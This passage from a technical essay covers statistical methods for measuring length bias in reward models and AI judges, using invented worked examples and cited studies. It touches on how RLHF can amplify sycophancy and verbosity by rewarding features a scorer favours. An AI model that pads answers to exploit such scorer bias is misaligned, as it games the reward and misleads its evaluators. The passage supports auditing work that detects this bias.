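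A straight line can still be a reasonable choice. Because the weights are never negative, its coefficient will be positive if the scorer rewards extra words at every length and negative if the scorer penalizes them at every length. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller warn that adding squared or higher terms can remove this guarantee. If the larger formula is still wrong, some weights may become negative, and the estimated effect can have the wrong sign. Kunievsky adds that, when the noise in the scores is equally large everywhere, no other well-behaved weighted average of slopes can be estimated more precisely. A line may be the best choice for an auditor who wants to know only the direction of an effect and has good reason to think it never reverses. The guarantee does not help with the invented scorer, whose slope changes sign at 400 words.

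The coefficient also answers one question exactly. Tilt the distribution of lengths very slightly toward longer responses, then divide the change in mean score by the change in mean length:

$$\left.\frac{dE_\delta[m(L)]/d\delta}{dE_\delta[L]/d\delta}\right|_{\delta=0}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(m(L),L)}{\mathrm{Var}(L)}=b$$

The fitted slope is therefore the change in score per 100-word increase in mean length when long responses become slightly more common. The average slope is the effect on the score of making every response slightly longer.

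### Matching the quantity to the question

This difference matters for training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study why chatbots become more inclined to agree with users' false beliefs, but their main theorem covers any measurable feature of a response, including length. They assume that training maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best possible policy under that rule keeps the original model's responses and multiplies the probability of each by a factor proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the training pressure. For weak pressure, the change in mean length on a prompt is approximately

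$$\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(L,r)=\beta\,b\,\mathrm{Var}(L)$$

with the covariance taken over the original model's responses to that prompt. In the example, the covariance is 0.33, so $\beta=0.1$ would lengthen the average response by about 3 words.

The average slope and the fitted slope can have opposite signs. If the longest responses had 700 words instead of 600, the average slope would still be positive, at +0.13, but the fitted slope would be −0.03. Training would at first make responses shorter, because the 200-word responses would score highest and the policy would produce them more often.

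To predict the direction of training, an auditor should not remove confounding between length and content. If a model's longer drafts also contain fewer mistakes, training will favor them even when length itself does not raise the score. Removing the confounding would instead test whether the scorer itself rewards length. The formula describes an ideal policy that can adjust the probability of each response separately, which real training only approximates, and it holds only under weak pressure. Under strong pressure, a few responses with very high rewards can dominate, and the direction may reverse.

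A verbosity prompt usually changes length by a large amount, so the relevant quantity is the level contrast, meaning the difference in score between the typical lengths with and without the prompt. In the example, a prompt that lengthened answers from 200 to 400 words would add 0.4 points, and one that lengthened them from 200 to 600 words would add nothing. These figures exclude the effect of any changes the prompt makes to content.

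To compare two models at equal length, an auditor needs the difference between their response curves at a stated length. Suppose one model always writes 200 words, the other always writes 600, and both follow the curve in the example. Their raw scores are equal, and would also be equal at any common length. A correction based on the fitted slope would still deduct 0.29 points from the 600-word model, and one based on the average slope would deduct 0.80. If the models follow different curves, their ranking may depend on the length at which the auditor compares them.

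Cutting every response by a fifth is a shift. In the example, it raises the mean score by 0.01 because the gain for the 600-word responses slightly outweighs the losses for the others. Multiplying the average slope by the average cut of 60 words would instead predict a loss of 0.12.

| Question | Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Which way will training first push a policy's length? | Covariance of length and reward among the original model's responses to each prompt | +0.33, toward longer responses |
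| Can a verbosity prompt inflate a score? | Level contrast between the lengths with and without the prompt | +0.4 from 200 to 400 words; 0 from 200 to 600 |
| How do two models compare at equal length? | Difference between their response curves at a stated length | 0 for two models on the same curve |
| What would cutting every answer by a fifth do? | Shift effect of multiplying each length by 0.8 | +0.01 |
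| What would one more sentence in every answer do? | Average slope times the length of the sentence | About +0.04 for 20 words |
| What would keeping longer drafts more often do? | Tilted-distribution effect | +0.07 when the mean length rises from 300 to 400 words |

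## Estimating the curve from responses that already exist

Many audits start from a table someone else made, where each row lists a prompt, a response, and the response's length and score. Calculating the response curve requires every response's score at every length, but the table gives each response's score at only one length. The analyst has to estimate the other scores from comparable responses.

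An invented table contains 200 responses, half to simple prompts and half to complex ones. Each response is either 200 or 400 words long.

| Kind of prompt | Responses of 200 words | Their mean score | Responses of 400 words | Their mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 80 | 4 | 20 | 5 |
| Complex | 20 | 2 | 80 | 3 |

For both kinds of prompt, the longer responses score one point higher. But averaging all the scores at each length, regardless of the kind of prompt, gives 3.6 at 200 words and 3.4 at 400, as if length slightly lowered the score. This happens because most of the 400-word responses answer complex prompts, where scores are low at both lengths.

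### Averaging the predictions of a regression

The most common remedy starts with a regression that predicts the score from length and from covariates, meaning other recorded features such as the topic, the prompt's difficulty and the model that wrote the response. Write $\hat\mu(x,\ell)$ for the predicted score of a response with covariates $x$ and length $\ell$. The analyst predicts a score for every row as if its response had 200 words, whatever its real length, and averages the predictions. Repeating this at each length traces out the curve:

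$$\hat m(\ell)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat\mu(X_i,\ell)$$

This method is called regression standardization. In the example, it gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 at 200 words and (5 + 3)/2 = 4 at 400, which recovers the one-point effect. It weights each kind of prompt by how often it occurs, whereas the coefficient of a fitted line gives the most weight to prompts whose responses vary most in length.

*Nonparametric methods for doubly robust estimation of continuous treatment effects* (Kennedy, Ma and colleagues, 2015) lists the conditions under which such a curve is causal: consistency, overlap and no unmeasured confounding. If there is unmeasured confounding, the curve is still an adjusted association, which may be useful.

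Standardization relies entirely on the regression. If the regression omits a bend in the curve or an interaction between length and topic, the average will contain the same error.

### Weighting by how common each length is

Another method models the lengths instead of the scores. The generalized propensity score $p(\ell\mid x)$ is the density of length $\ell$ among responses with covariates $x$, and $p(\ell)$ is the density of that length among all responses. Each response gets the weight $p(\ell)/p(\ell\mid x)$, so a response with an unusual length for its kind of prompt counts for more.

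In the example, 200-word responses make up 50 percent of all responses, 80 percent of responses to simple prompts and 20 percent of responses to complex prompts. Each 200-word response therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 if its prompt is simple and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 if its prompt is complex. The weighted mean score is 3 at 200 words, and the same calculation gives 4 at 400 words.

Real lengths take hundreds of values, so the analyst has to model a whole density. In their study of nurse staffing in hospitals, Kennedy and colleagues first predict the mean and spread of the dose from the covariates, then estimate the distribution of the residuals with a smooth curve. For text, using the logarithm of length makes sense because lengths have a long right tail. The change of scale doesn't affect the weights, because the conversion factor cancels in the ratio.

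Weighting fails when the density model is wrong, and it is imprecise when some weights are very large. If only one simple prompt in a hundred gets a 400-word answer, the estimate for simple prompts at that length depends on those few answers, each with a large weight.

### The doubly robust curve

Kennedy and colleagues combine both models into a "pseudo-outcome", an adjusted score for each response. For a response with score $S$, length $L$ and covariates $X$, it is

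$$\hat\xi=\underbrace{\frac{\hat p(L)}{\hat p(L\mid X)}\,\big[S-\hat\mu(X,L)\big]}_{\text{weighted residual}}+\underbrace{\hat m(L)}_{\text{standardized prediction}}$$

The first term is the regression's error on this response, weighted by the propensity score. The second is the regression's estimate of the curve at the response's own length. If the regression is right, its errors average out to zero whatever the weights, so a wrong density model doesn't bias the estimate. If the regression is wrong but the density model is right, the weighted errors exactly cancel the error in the second term.

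Suppose the analyst's regression ignores whether a prompt is simple or complex and so predicts 3.6 for every 200-word response. For simple prompts, the error is +0.4 and the weight is 0.625, so the pseudo-outcome is 3.6 + 0.625 × 0.4 = 3.85. For complex prompts, the error is −1.6 and the weight is 2.5, so the pseudo-outcome is 3.6 − 2.5 × 1.6 = −0.4. The mean over the 80 responses to simple prompts and the 20 to complex prompts is 3.0, the correct value. A single pseudo-outcome far outside the scorer's range is not a problem, because only the averages matter.

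| Regression | Density model | Estimate at 200 words | Estimate at 400 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes kind of prompt | Includes it | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Includes kind of prompt | Omits it | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Omits it | Includes kind of prompt | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Omits it | Omits it | 3.6 | 3.4 |

The estimator is therefore doubly robust, but it does not correct for a confounder that both models omit, as the last row shows.

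The final step is to smooth the pseudo-outcomes against length. Kennedy and colleagues fit a short straight line around each dose, using only observations within a distance $h$, the bandwidth. The error at any one dose is then of the order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nh}}+h^2+r\,s$$

where $r$ and $s$ are the errors of the density model and the regression. A narrow bandwidth leaves few observations in each window, which inflates the first term, and a wide one flattens real bends, which inflates the second. With the best compromise, halving the error takes between five and six times as much data, where an ordinary average would need four times as much. Since $r$ and $s$ enter as a product, two mediocre models can still give a good curve.

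Kennedy and colleagues choose $h$ by leaving out one observation at a time and checking how well the curve predicts the omitted observation's pseudo-outcome. Their theory assumes that observations are independent, but responses to the same prompt are not. An auditor should instead leave out all responses to a prompt together, and resample whole prompts when computing standard errors.

They tested the methods on 500 simulated datasets with a yes-or-no outcome. These are the average biases with 1,000 observations, in percentage points:

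| Method | Neither model right | Only density model right | Only regression right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression standardization | 2.62 | 2.62 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Weighting | 2.38 | 0.86 | 2.38 | 0.86 |
| Doubly robust | 2.03 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The doubly robust curve protects against a wrong model, but it was less precise than standardization when both models were right, with a typical error of 2.25 points compared with 1.53. An analyst with good reason to trust the regression may prefer standardization.

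The hospital data show why it helps to estimate the whole curve. An earlier study compared hospitals with higher and lower nurse staffing and found that the better-staffed ones were less likely to be penalized for readmitting too many patients. Across 2,976 hospitals, Kennedy and colleagues estimated that the chance of a penalty stayed at about 73 percent up to five nursing hours per patient day, then fell to about 60 percent at eleven, so extra staff seemed to help only above five hours.

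### Confidence intervals and a test for a flat curve

Smoothing biases the estimate wherever the true curve bends, and the bias is hard to estimate. The confidence intervals of Kennedy and colleagues are therefore for a smoothed version of the curve rather than the true curve. *Doubly robust pointwise confidence intervals for a monotonic continuous treatment effect curve* (Doss, 2025) avoids the problem by assuming that the curve never changes direction.

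To get an interval at, for example, 300 words, the analyst first fits the best never-decreasing curve to the pseudo-outcomes. The analyst then picks a candidate value, such as 3.5, and refits the curve so that it passes through 3.5 at 300 words. If the sum of squared errors rises by more than a threshold, the analyst rejects 3.5. The interval consists of all the values that are not rejected. Fitting the curve itself doesn't require choosing a bandwidth.

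The right threshold depends on how flat the true curve is near that length, which nobody knows. Doss's simulations suggest that the threshold rises with flatness, so an analyst can assume a very flat curve and accept a slightly wide interval. The threshold for a 95 percent interval rises only from 1.65 to 2.57 over the range that Doss tabulates. In simulations with 1,000 observations, the intervals had accurate coverage and were usually the shortest or close to it. Every method failed at a dose where the slope changed abruptly, as it would at 300 words if a scorer penalized length beyond that point at a fixed rate. In the hospital data, inference was also less reliable near the edges, where observations were few.

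Doss says a curve that changes direction may indicate missing confounders. That suspicion is reasonable for a medicine that should never do harm, but it is a poor rule for length, because a scorer may well reward detail up to a point and penalize it after that. An auditor should use these intervals only for ranges of length where there is an independent reason to expect a single direction.

Doss, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A nonparametric doubly robust test for a continuous treatment effect*, test whether the curve is flat, without assuming a direction. Their statistic measures the squared distance between the smoothed curve and a horizontal line at the mean pseudo-outcome $\bar\xi$:

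$$T=n\sqrt{h}\int\big(\hat m_h(\ell)-\bar\xi\big)^2\,w(\ell)\,d\ell$$

where $\hat m_h$ is the smoothed curve and $w$ lets the analyst give some lengths more importance. To find out how large $T$ gets by chance, the analyst starts from the horizontal line, adds back each response's residual with a randomly chosen sign, and recomputes $T$. Many repetitions give the distribution of $T$ for a flat curve. Ordinary resampling of the rows gives the wrong distribution. The R package DRDRtest carries out the procedure.

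One of their simulations used a curve with a bump in the middle. A doubly robust test that first split the dose at its midpoint never detected the effect, because the two halves had the same average. In another simulation, with a simpler curve that moved in one direction, splitting the dose worked better than the new test. In updated hospital data, the estimated curve for rural hospitals was wavy, but the test gave a p-value of 0.28, so the waves were probably noise. Bends in an estimated length curve could also be noise, so they should be tested the same way.

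### The conflict between adjustment and overlap

All of this takes the list of covariates as given. A list with only the topic and the model that wrote the response leaves out accuracy, completeness and tone. The text contains all three, so the natural next step is to adjust for the whole text, for instance by using an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a passage.

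But the text also determines its own length. Every response with exactly the same text as a given 400-word answer has 400 words, so the density $p(\ell\mid x)$ is zero at all other lengths and the weights are useless. A regression on text and length doesn't work either, because the text already contains the length, and the regression can fit the scores without using the length variable.

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, propose a way to restore overlap for features that are either present or absent, such as politeness in an email. They divide the text into a part that depends only on the feature, a part that depends only on other things such as the topic, and a part that depends on both. For example, the word "please" shows that an email is polite but may not indicate its topic. If an analyst can discard the first part, the rest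 may no longer reveal whether the feature is present, which would restore overlap.

Nobody has to find that part by hand. Write $Q(1,T)$ and $Q(0,T)$ for the expected outcome of an email with text $T$ if it is polite and if it is not. Gui and Veitch prove that adjusting for these two numbers is enough:

$$\tau=E\Big[E[S\mid Q(0,T),Q(1,T),A=1]-E[S\mid Q(0,T),Q(1,T),A=0]\;\Big|\;A=1\Big]$$

where $A=1$ marks polite emails and $S$ is the outcome. A polite and a rude email can easily have the same pair of predicted outcomes, although no two such emails have the same text. The estimate $\tau$ is the average effect of politeness among the polite emails, with the part of the text that depends on both politeness and other things held fixed.

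A language model learns to predict both outcomes from the text. A simple second model estimates the probability of politeness from those two predictions alone, and a doubly robust formula combines the results. The proof assumes that the text contains all the confounders, that readers perceive the feature as the writer intended it, and that overlap holds once the analyst has discarded the part of the text specific to the feature.

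Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music, with simulated outcomes and a known effect of either 1 or 0. With noisy outcomes, the average bias was at most 0.09, against about 0.5 for a simpler method that used only the predicted outcomes. With little noise, weak confounding and no true effect, their method had slightly more bias, at 0.114 against 0.076. Their 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true effect in only 57 to 87 percent of simulations, against at most 2 percent for the simpler method. In real complaints to an American financial regulator, the raw data linked politeness to a 4-point lower chance of a reply within 15 days. After adjustment, the estimated effect of politeness was a 20-point increase in that chance.

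To extend this method to length, the language model would have to predict a score at every length instead of just two scores, and learn to do so from texts that each have only one length. The method also needs information in the text that it can discard. Filler might qualify, because it adds words without changing the content. If every extra word carries content, no part of the text depends on length alone, and the lack of overlap is real.

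The theorem behind the confidence intervals assumes that the outcome is still partly random once the text is known. A reward model normally gives the same prompt and response the same score every time, so the theorem's guarantee does not directly apply.

*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) handles the conflict by removing the feature from the embedding. Feldman and colleagues "steer" a language model by strengthening one of its internal features while it writes, then compare texts where the feature is strong with texts where it is weak. The unaltered embeddings predicted almost perfectly which group a text belonged to, which left no overlap between the groups. The researchers therefore predict each number in the embedding from the group, subtract the prediction, and adjust for what is left.

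They prove that the bias is at most $2K\delta$, where $K$ is the most that the expected outcome can change per unit of change in the text's other features. $\delta$ is the largest difference in those features that remains between the two groups among texts with the same adjusted embedding. In simulations based on more than 600,000 generated texts, with a true effect of 5, the adjusted embeddings gave much less bias than the full ones. However, the simulated outcomes depended on the adjusted embeddings, so the method had exactly the covariates it needed.

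For ordinary responses of different lengths, subtracting predictions could undo the adjustment. Suppose long answers contain three more facts than short ones on average, and one number in the embedding counts facts. After the subtraction, both groups have the same average on that number, so adjusting for it can no longer remove the effect of the three extra facts. In a linear regression, the estimated effect of length would then equal the raw difference in means. The bound reflects this, because $\delta$ stays large. The method suits texts whose other features barely differ between the groups. Careful steering may meet this condition, but a table of existing responses usually won't.

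An auditor with existing responses is probably better off adjusting for a short list of covariates chosen by hand, such as correctness, the number of distinct claims and which model wrote the response. These can vary among responses of the same length, and readers can see what the analysis left out.

### Several responses to the same prompt

Ansari and colleagues reduced confounding by comparing answers to the same question. Feldman and colleagues do something similar when they keep only those source texts that produced both a strong and a weak version. In a regression, the analyst gives each prompt its own intercept, called a fixed effect:

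$$S_{ij}=\alpha_i+f(L_{ij})+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

for response $j$ to prompt $i$. The intercept $\alpha_i$ absorbs everything that the responses to a prompt have in common, including its topic, its difficulty and the amount of explanation it calls for. The analyst need not measure any of these. In the example at the start of this section, prompt intercepts would recover the one-point effect without anyone labeling prompts as simple or complex, as long as enough prompts had responses of both lengths.

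Responses to the same prompt still differ in more than length. Suppose a model writes eight drafts of a proof. Some prove the result in 300 words, while others go through several failed approaches and stop after 900. The long drafts score lower because they are wrong, but this appears in the regression as an effect of length. On a different prompt, the longer drafts may score higher because they include an important exception. Controlling for correctness and for which model wrote the response helps, but sampling several drafts does not randomize their length, because the same random choices that make a draft longer also change what it says.

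A regression with prompt intercepts also assumes that length has the same effect on every prompt, which lets it combine data from different prompts into one curve. For example, factual questions might supply the change in score from 50 to 100 words, and essays the change from 400 to 800. If length affects scores differently for these two kinds of prompt, the combined curve describes neither. Plotting a separate curve for each kind of prompt will often reveal the problem.

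Unlike a hospital researcher, an auditor who still has access to the model that wrote the responses can sample a hundred more drafts per prompt and measure directly how often each length occurs for that prompt. The density model then hardly depends on assumptions, and the doubly robust curve can tolerate a poor regression on the prompts' features. The curve still can't correct for differences in content between drafts.

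### When there are no comparable responses

Finer adjustment makes overlap harder to achieve. Consider three equally common kinds of prompt, with lengths spread evenly over these ranges:

| Kind of prompt | Lengths in the data | Share outside the range if 20 percent longer | Average distance outside, for those responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 20 to 150 words | 19% | 15 words |
| Explanation | 150 to 600 words | 22% | 60 words |
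| Essay | 400 to 1,200 words | 25% | 120 words |

No length occurs in all three rows, so the data don't determine the response curve over all prompts at any length.

With a yes-or-no feature and few covariates, a simple cross-tabulation shows such gaps. Ring and Schomaker (2025), in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*, note that this does not work for a continuous dose, which has more possible values than the data have rows. Looking for low values of the generalized propensity score is a partial substitute, but it requires a density model and assumes that every unit needs support at every dose. Their diagnostic moves each observation to the dose of interest and measures how much data lies nearby. The analyst has to decide what counts as nearby and how much data is enough. For length, one could count the responses to similar prompts whose lengths are within 10 percent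 of the new length.

Ring and Schomaker discuss several ways to handle a lack of overlap, including dropping covariates. Ignoring the kind of prompt would give the table an unbroken range from 20 to 1,200 words, but would bring back the confounding that the adjustment was meant to remove.

Trimming restricts the analysis to a population with overlap, which here means explanations and essays between 400 and 600 words. The curve is then credible, but it provides no evidence about factual questions, and the audit report should state this limit.

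The analyst can also estimate a shift effect, such as the effect of making every response 20 percent longer. In the table, 78 percent of the lengthened responses stay within the range of lengths observed for their kind of prompt, so the estimate relies mostly on data. However, it doesn't show how the scorer would treat a 600-word answer to a factual question.

Reporting bounds leaves the original question unchanged. In *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026) estimate the part of a shift's result that the data support and bound the rest. They assume that the mean outcome changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. For a dose outside the supported region, they use the estimate at a point inside it, such as the nearest one, and allow an error of $K$ times the distance between the two.

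Suppose the score can change by at most 0.5 points per 100 words. The 20 percent shift in the table moves responses an average of 15 words beyond their range, counting those that stay inside as zero. The mean score after the shift is therefore uncertain by ±0.08 points, not counting sampling error. Setting every response to 600 words instead puts the factual answers 450 words beyond their range. This averages 150 words over all responses, so the uncertainty grows to ±0.75 points.

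The result depends on $K$, and the data cannot show how steep the curve is where there are no data. Koo and colleagues use the steep slopes of the fitted regression inside the region as a benchmark for $K$ and recommend reporting results for several values of $K$. In their simulations, standard 95 percent intervals that ignored the lack of overlap contained the true value as little as 60 percent of the time, and coverage did not steadily improve with larger samples. Their own intervals had at least 95 percent coverage in every setting. Coverage fell to 93 percent on average when they set $K$ to a quarter of its correct value.

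They also reanalyzed data on 259 women in California exposed to seven classes of pesticide. Cutting exposure to all seven by 20 percent left at least 97 percent of the women within the range of the data. Cutting exposure to only neonicotinoids by 5 percent moved a quarter of them outside that range, because women with high exposure to one class usually had high exposure to several others. The standard analysis found an effect on high blood pressure for every reduction in neonicotinoids. With a moderate value of $K$, the bounds were consistent with no effect for any reduction of 5 percent or more.

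Longer responses tend to have more list items, headings and bold text. If a response is made a third longer but keeps the same three bullet points, its combination of length and formatting may be uncommon in the data, even if many responses have the new length. Adding formatting in proportion to the length would probably produce a common combination.

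## Estimating the curve by rewriting responses to several lengths

An auditor who can still run the scorer can have a language model rewrite a response to another length and then score the new version. Both versions answer the same prompt and start from the same content, which removes much of the confounding, but the rewriter also makes changes nobody requested. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) train reward models on rewritten answers in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, but they call changing only one attribute perfectly intractable and describe their rewrites as approximations.

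### How rewriting twice cancels errors

A language model that lengthens an answer may also correct its spelling, make its tone more formal and add headings. Subtracting the original's score from the rewrite's score counts all of these changes as an effect of length. Reber and colleagues avoid this problem by rewriting twice, in a method they call RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators). For a short answer, GPT-4o writes a longer version, with instructions to change nothing else, and then shortens that version. RATE compares the scores of the two rewrites and doesn't use the original's score. If GPT-4o corrected the spelling in the first rewrite, both rewrites have correct spelling, so spelling can't explain a difference between their scores. For a long answer, GPT-4o writes a shorter version first and then lengthens it.

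Write $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ for a rewrite that makes text $y$ longer and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ for one that makes it shorter. The estimated effect for response $y_i$ is

$$\delta_i=\begin{cases}S(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1))-S(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1),0)) & \text{if } y_i \text{ is short}\\[4pt] S(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0),1))-S(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0)) & \text{if } y_i \text{ is long}\end{cases}$$

and the mean of $\delta_i$ over all responses estimates the average treatment effect.

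One of the paper's printed examples is a forum post about video games, written without capital letters. ArmoRM, a reward model, scored the original 0.117, the lengthened version 0.155, and the lengthened version 0.147 after it was shortened again. The estimated effect of length is 0.038 with a single rewrite and 0.007 with RATE. Tidier prose probably explains much of the difference, though some content from the first rewrite may also have remained after the second. Across the paper's eight printed length examples for this dataset, the average effect is 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with RATE.

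RATE is unbiased under two assumptions. One is that rewriting errors don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so that GPT-4o is as likely to fix a typo when shortening as when lengthening. The other is that the errors add to the score without interacting with length. The score then splits into a part $A$ that depends on length $w$ and on the features $z$ that the rewriter never changes, and a part $B$ that depends on the features $\xi$ that it may change:

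$$S=A(w,z)+B(\xi)$$

Each rewrite has a new $\xi$ drawn from the same distribution, so the average of $B$ is the same for both rewrites. Subtracting their average scores cancels $B$ and leaves $A(1,z)-A(0,z)$, the effect of length. With a single rewrite, the comparison is with the original, which still has its own $\xi$, including its typos, so $B$ doesn't cancel.

The second assumption can fail even when the first holds. Suppose the rewriter puts headings in every text. Headings might add 0.5 points to a 400-word answer but only 0.1 points to a 100-word answer, where they are hardly needed. The rewriter makes the same off-target change whether it lengthens or shortens a text, but the estimated effect of length still includes the 0.4-point difference in what the headings add.

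### How well RATE performs

To test RATE against a known answer, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. They then estimated the effect of beginning with a vowel on a reward model's score, an effect that should be close to zero. In one review with typos in 30 percent of its words, the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the first rewrite and stayed there after the second. With a single rewrite, those two points would be counted as an effect of the opening vowel. As the researchers added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate and the simple difference in means both moved further from zero, while RATE's estimate stayed near it.

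The second rewrite mattered less in the experiment on length and the film-review classifier, where a single rewrite also gave an estimated effect near zero. However, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the researchers strengthened the correlation between length and positive reviews.

In another test, the researchers measured the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores while making helpful answers increasingly likely to be complex. The simple difference rose, while RATE's estimate stayed much closer to constant. Nobody knows the true effect, so the test shows that the estimate is stable but not that it is accurate. The researchers never tested whether RATE recovers a known, nonzero effect of length, which is what an auditor would most like to know.

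On leading reward models, the simple difference in means gave a much larger effect of length than RATE did. NCSOFT made one of these models by trying to remove several biases, including length bias, from an earlier model. RATE's estimates suggest that this reduced length bias less than the simple comparison implies. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons.

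That conclusion doesn't hold for every reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applied the same double rewrite to answers to 100 user questions. Four reward models preferred the longer version 60.1 percent of the time on average, while human annotators preferred it 33.7 percent of the time. Length bias can therefore still be substantial after correction, even if simple comparisons overstate it. The 60.1 percent figure gives narrow and wide wins the same weight.

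### A grid of target lengths

RATE has only two settings, longer and shorter. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) also compares only two conditions when it tests its reward models on lengthened answers. A response curve needs more settings. No published audit appears to have rewritten one set of responses to a full range of lengths, so the design below is a proposal, though parts of it have precedents.

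For each response, the auditor requests five rewrites, at 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 and 2 times its current length. Each rewrite starts from the original, and the instructions name the edit (padding, for example) and differ only in the target. The same-length rewrite is the control. It has had its spelling corrected and its tone changed like the others, so the effect of a target $k$ is

$$D_i(k)=S(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,k))-S(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1))$$

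Here is an invented result for responses that originally had 200 words and scored 5.0 on average:

| Requested length | Mean length achieved | Mean score | Difference from the original | Difference from the same-length rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times | 120 words | 5.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 0.75 times | 160 words | 5.3 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| 1 time | 200 words | 5.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 times | 280 words | 5.7 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
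| 2 times | 340 words | 5.6 | +0.6 | +0.1 |

Rewriting alone adds half a point to the score. With the control for this effect, the curve rises up to about 280 words and then levels off or falls slightly. Without the control, the auditor would conclude that shortening these answers never lowers their scores.

The closest precedent is *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI judges still pick the right answer after padding makes the wrong one longer. It pads to about 1.5 times the original length on one benchmark and about twice on another, and warns against comparing the two results directly. The questions also differ, so the two amounts of padding don't form a curve. The paper also includes a version rewritten to within 20 percent of the original length, but it tests for a preference about style because the rewriting instructions call for a more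 formal and authoritative tone, which instructions for a neutral control should not do.

Li and colleagues also found that measured accuracy varied by up to 40 percentage points depending on which model wrote the flawed answers. An auditor should therefore run at least part of the grid with a second rewriter. Another check is to change the length without a language model. *BabelJudge* (2026) drops an answer's final sentences or appends repeated sentences, with a severity parameter setting the amount. These edits leave the remaining wording unchanged, but the results read less like a chatbot's answers.

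Rewriting each response to several multiples of its original length estimates shift effects, such as the effect of making every response 1.5 times as long. It doesn't directly give the response curve at 300 words, which would require rewriting every response to 300 words, even if that makes a 50-word answer six times as long. The auditor can limit the curve to lengths that most responses can reach with moderate edits, and report which responses are missing at each length.

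The auditor can fit the curves with a separate intercept for each original response. With five points per response, a quadratic in the logarithm of length is about as much as the data can support. Fitting a separate curve to each response and then averaging also shows whether the curves for essays and factual answers have different shapes.

Five versions each of 100 responses give 500 scores but only 100 independent units, so the auditor should cluster standard errors by prompt. Ansari and colleagues grouped their confidence intervals by question for this reason. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), a study of empathy in chatbots, clusters by prompt and fits a separate intercept for each of its 50 prompts. It found that GPT-4o, as a judge, scored replies 0.0067 points higher per additional word. The study used the chatbot's own replies, which differed in length without being rewritten,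 so that slope may include effects of content.

### Requested and achieved length

In the invented table, a request for twice the length produced only 1.7 times the length. Real models often miss by more. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, gave 26 models 360 writing tasks with ten target lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words, or Chinese characters for the Chinese tasks. They measured

$$\text{length deviation}=\frac{\text{achieved length}-\text{requested length}}{\text{requested length}}$$

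When the instruction asked for an exact length, the average absolute deviation from the target was 13 percent for o3-mini, 31 percent for GPT-4o and 70 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Most models followed short targets reasonably well and did much worse on long ones. Zhang and colleagues note that positive and negative deviations cancel in an average, so an auditor should report the spread of achieved lengths as well as the mean.

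One likely cause is that models miscount their own words. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) asked three small models to estimate the length of text they had written, and found larger errors for longer texts. Llama 3.1 8B counted words more accurately than tokens, and it also followed word limits better than token limits. Newer models are probably more accurate, and rewriting to a target length may be easier than writing from scratch because the original provides a reference. Either way, an auditor can use a short program to count the words and request another attempt if the length is off.

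Li and colleagues aimed for twice the original length and regenerated any padded answer outside the range of 1.7 to 2.3 times that length. Some responses may never reach the range, most likely because there is little more to say. If the auditor drops those responses at one target length but keeps them at another, they would be comparing different sets of prompts. The auditor should therefore either drop them at every target length or keep the best attempt for each response.

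Even within the range, achieved lengths differ for reasons that can affect the score. Of two answers with the same target, the one with more left to explain will probably come out longer. Plotting score against achieved length therefore brings back some of the confounding that rewriting was meant to remove. Plotting against requested length avoids that problem but gives the wrong slope. In the table, going from the 1× target to the 1.5× target adds 0.2 points. Dividing by the 100 extra words requested gives 0.20 points per 100 words, but the rewrites added only 80 words, so the slope is 0.25 points per 100 words. It is better to group the versions by requested length and divide the change in mean score by the change in mean achieved length.

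### Why direction matters more for length than for typos

RATE cancels the effect of correcting typos because a language model corrects them whether it is lengthening or shortening a text. Changes in content are harder to cancel, because the model has to add material to lengthen a text and remove material to shorten it. These off-target changes differ by direction, which violates RATE's first assumption.

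Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate their length edit with a 10-word sentence about exercise improving the heart, muscles and stress. The 41-word version recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, mentions resistance training and refers to cortisol levels instead of stress. A scorer that rates the longer version higher might be responding to the added facts or the technical vocabulary.

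*RewardExplainer* (2026) measured the quality of rewrites that add or remove an attribute, though not length in particular. GPT-5-mini rated ordinary rewrites 9.38 out of 10 on average when they added an attribute and 7.97 when they removed one. GPT-4.1-mini's averages were 9.44 and 8.43. The paper's rewriting method reduced the gap to about 0.3 points with both graders, so whether a rewrite adds or removes an attribute matters less with a better rewriting method.

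Severe compression also changes style. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) has models compress their answers to several degrees and reports that the compressed answers lose many function words, such as "the" and "of", and read like telegrams. It treats its automatic judges as reliable only for the mildest compression and excludes the most severe level.

In the grid, let $e(k)$ be the average effect on the score of everything besides length that the rewriter changes when the target is $k$. If the errors add to the score, then

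$$E[D(k)]=\text{effect of length}+e(k)-e(1)$$

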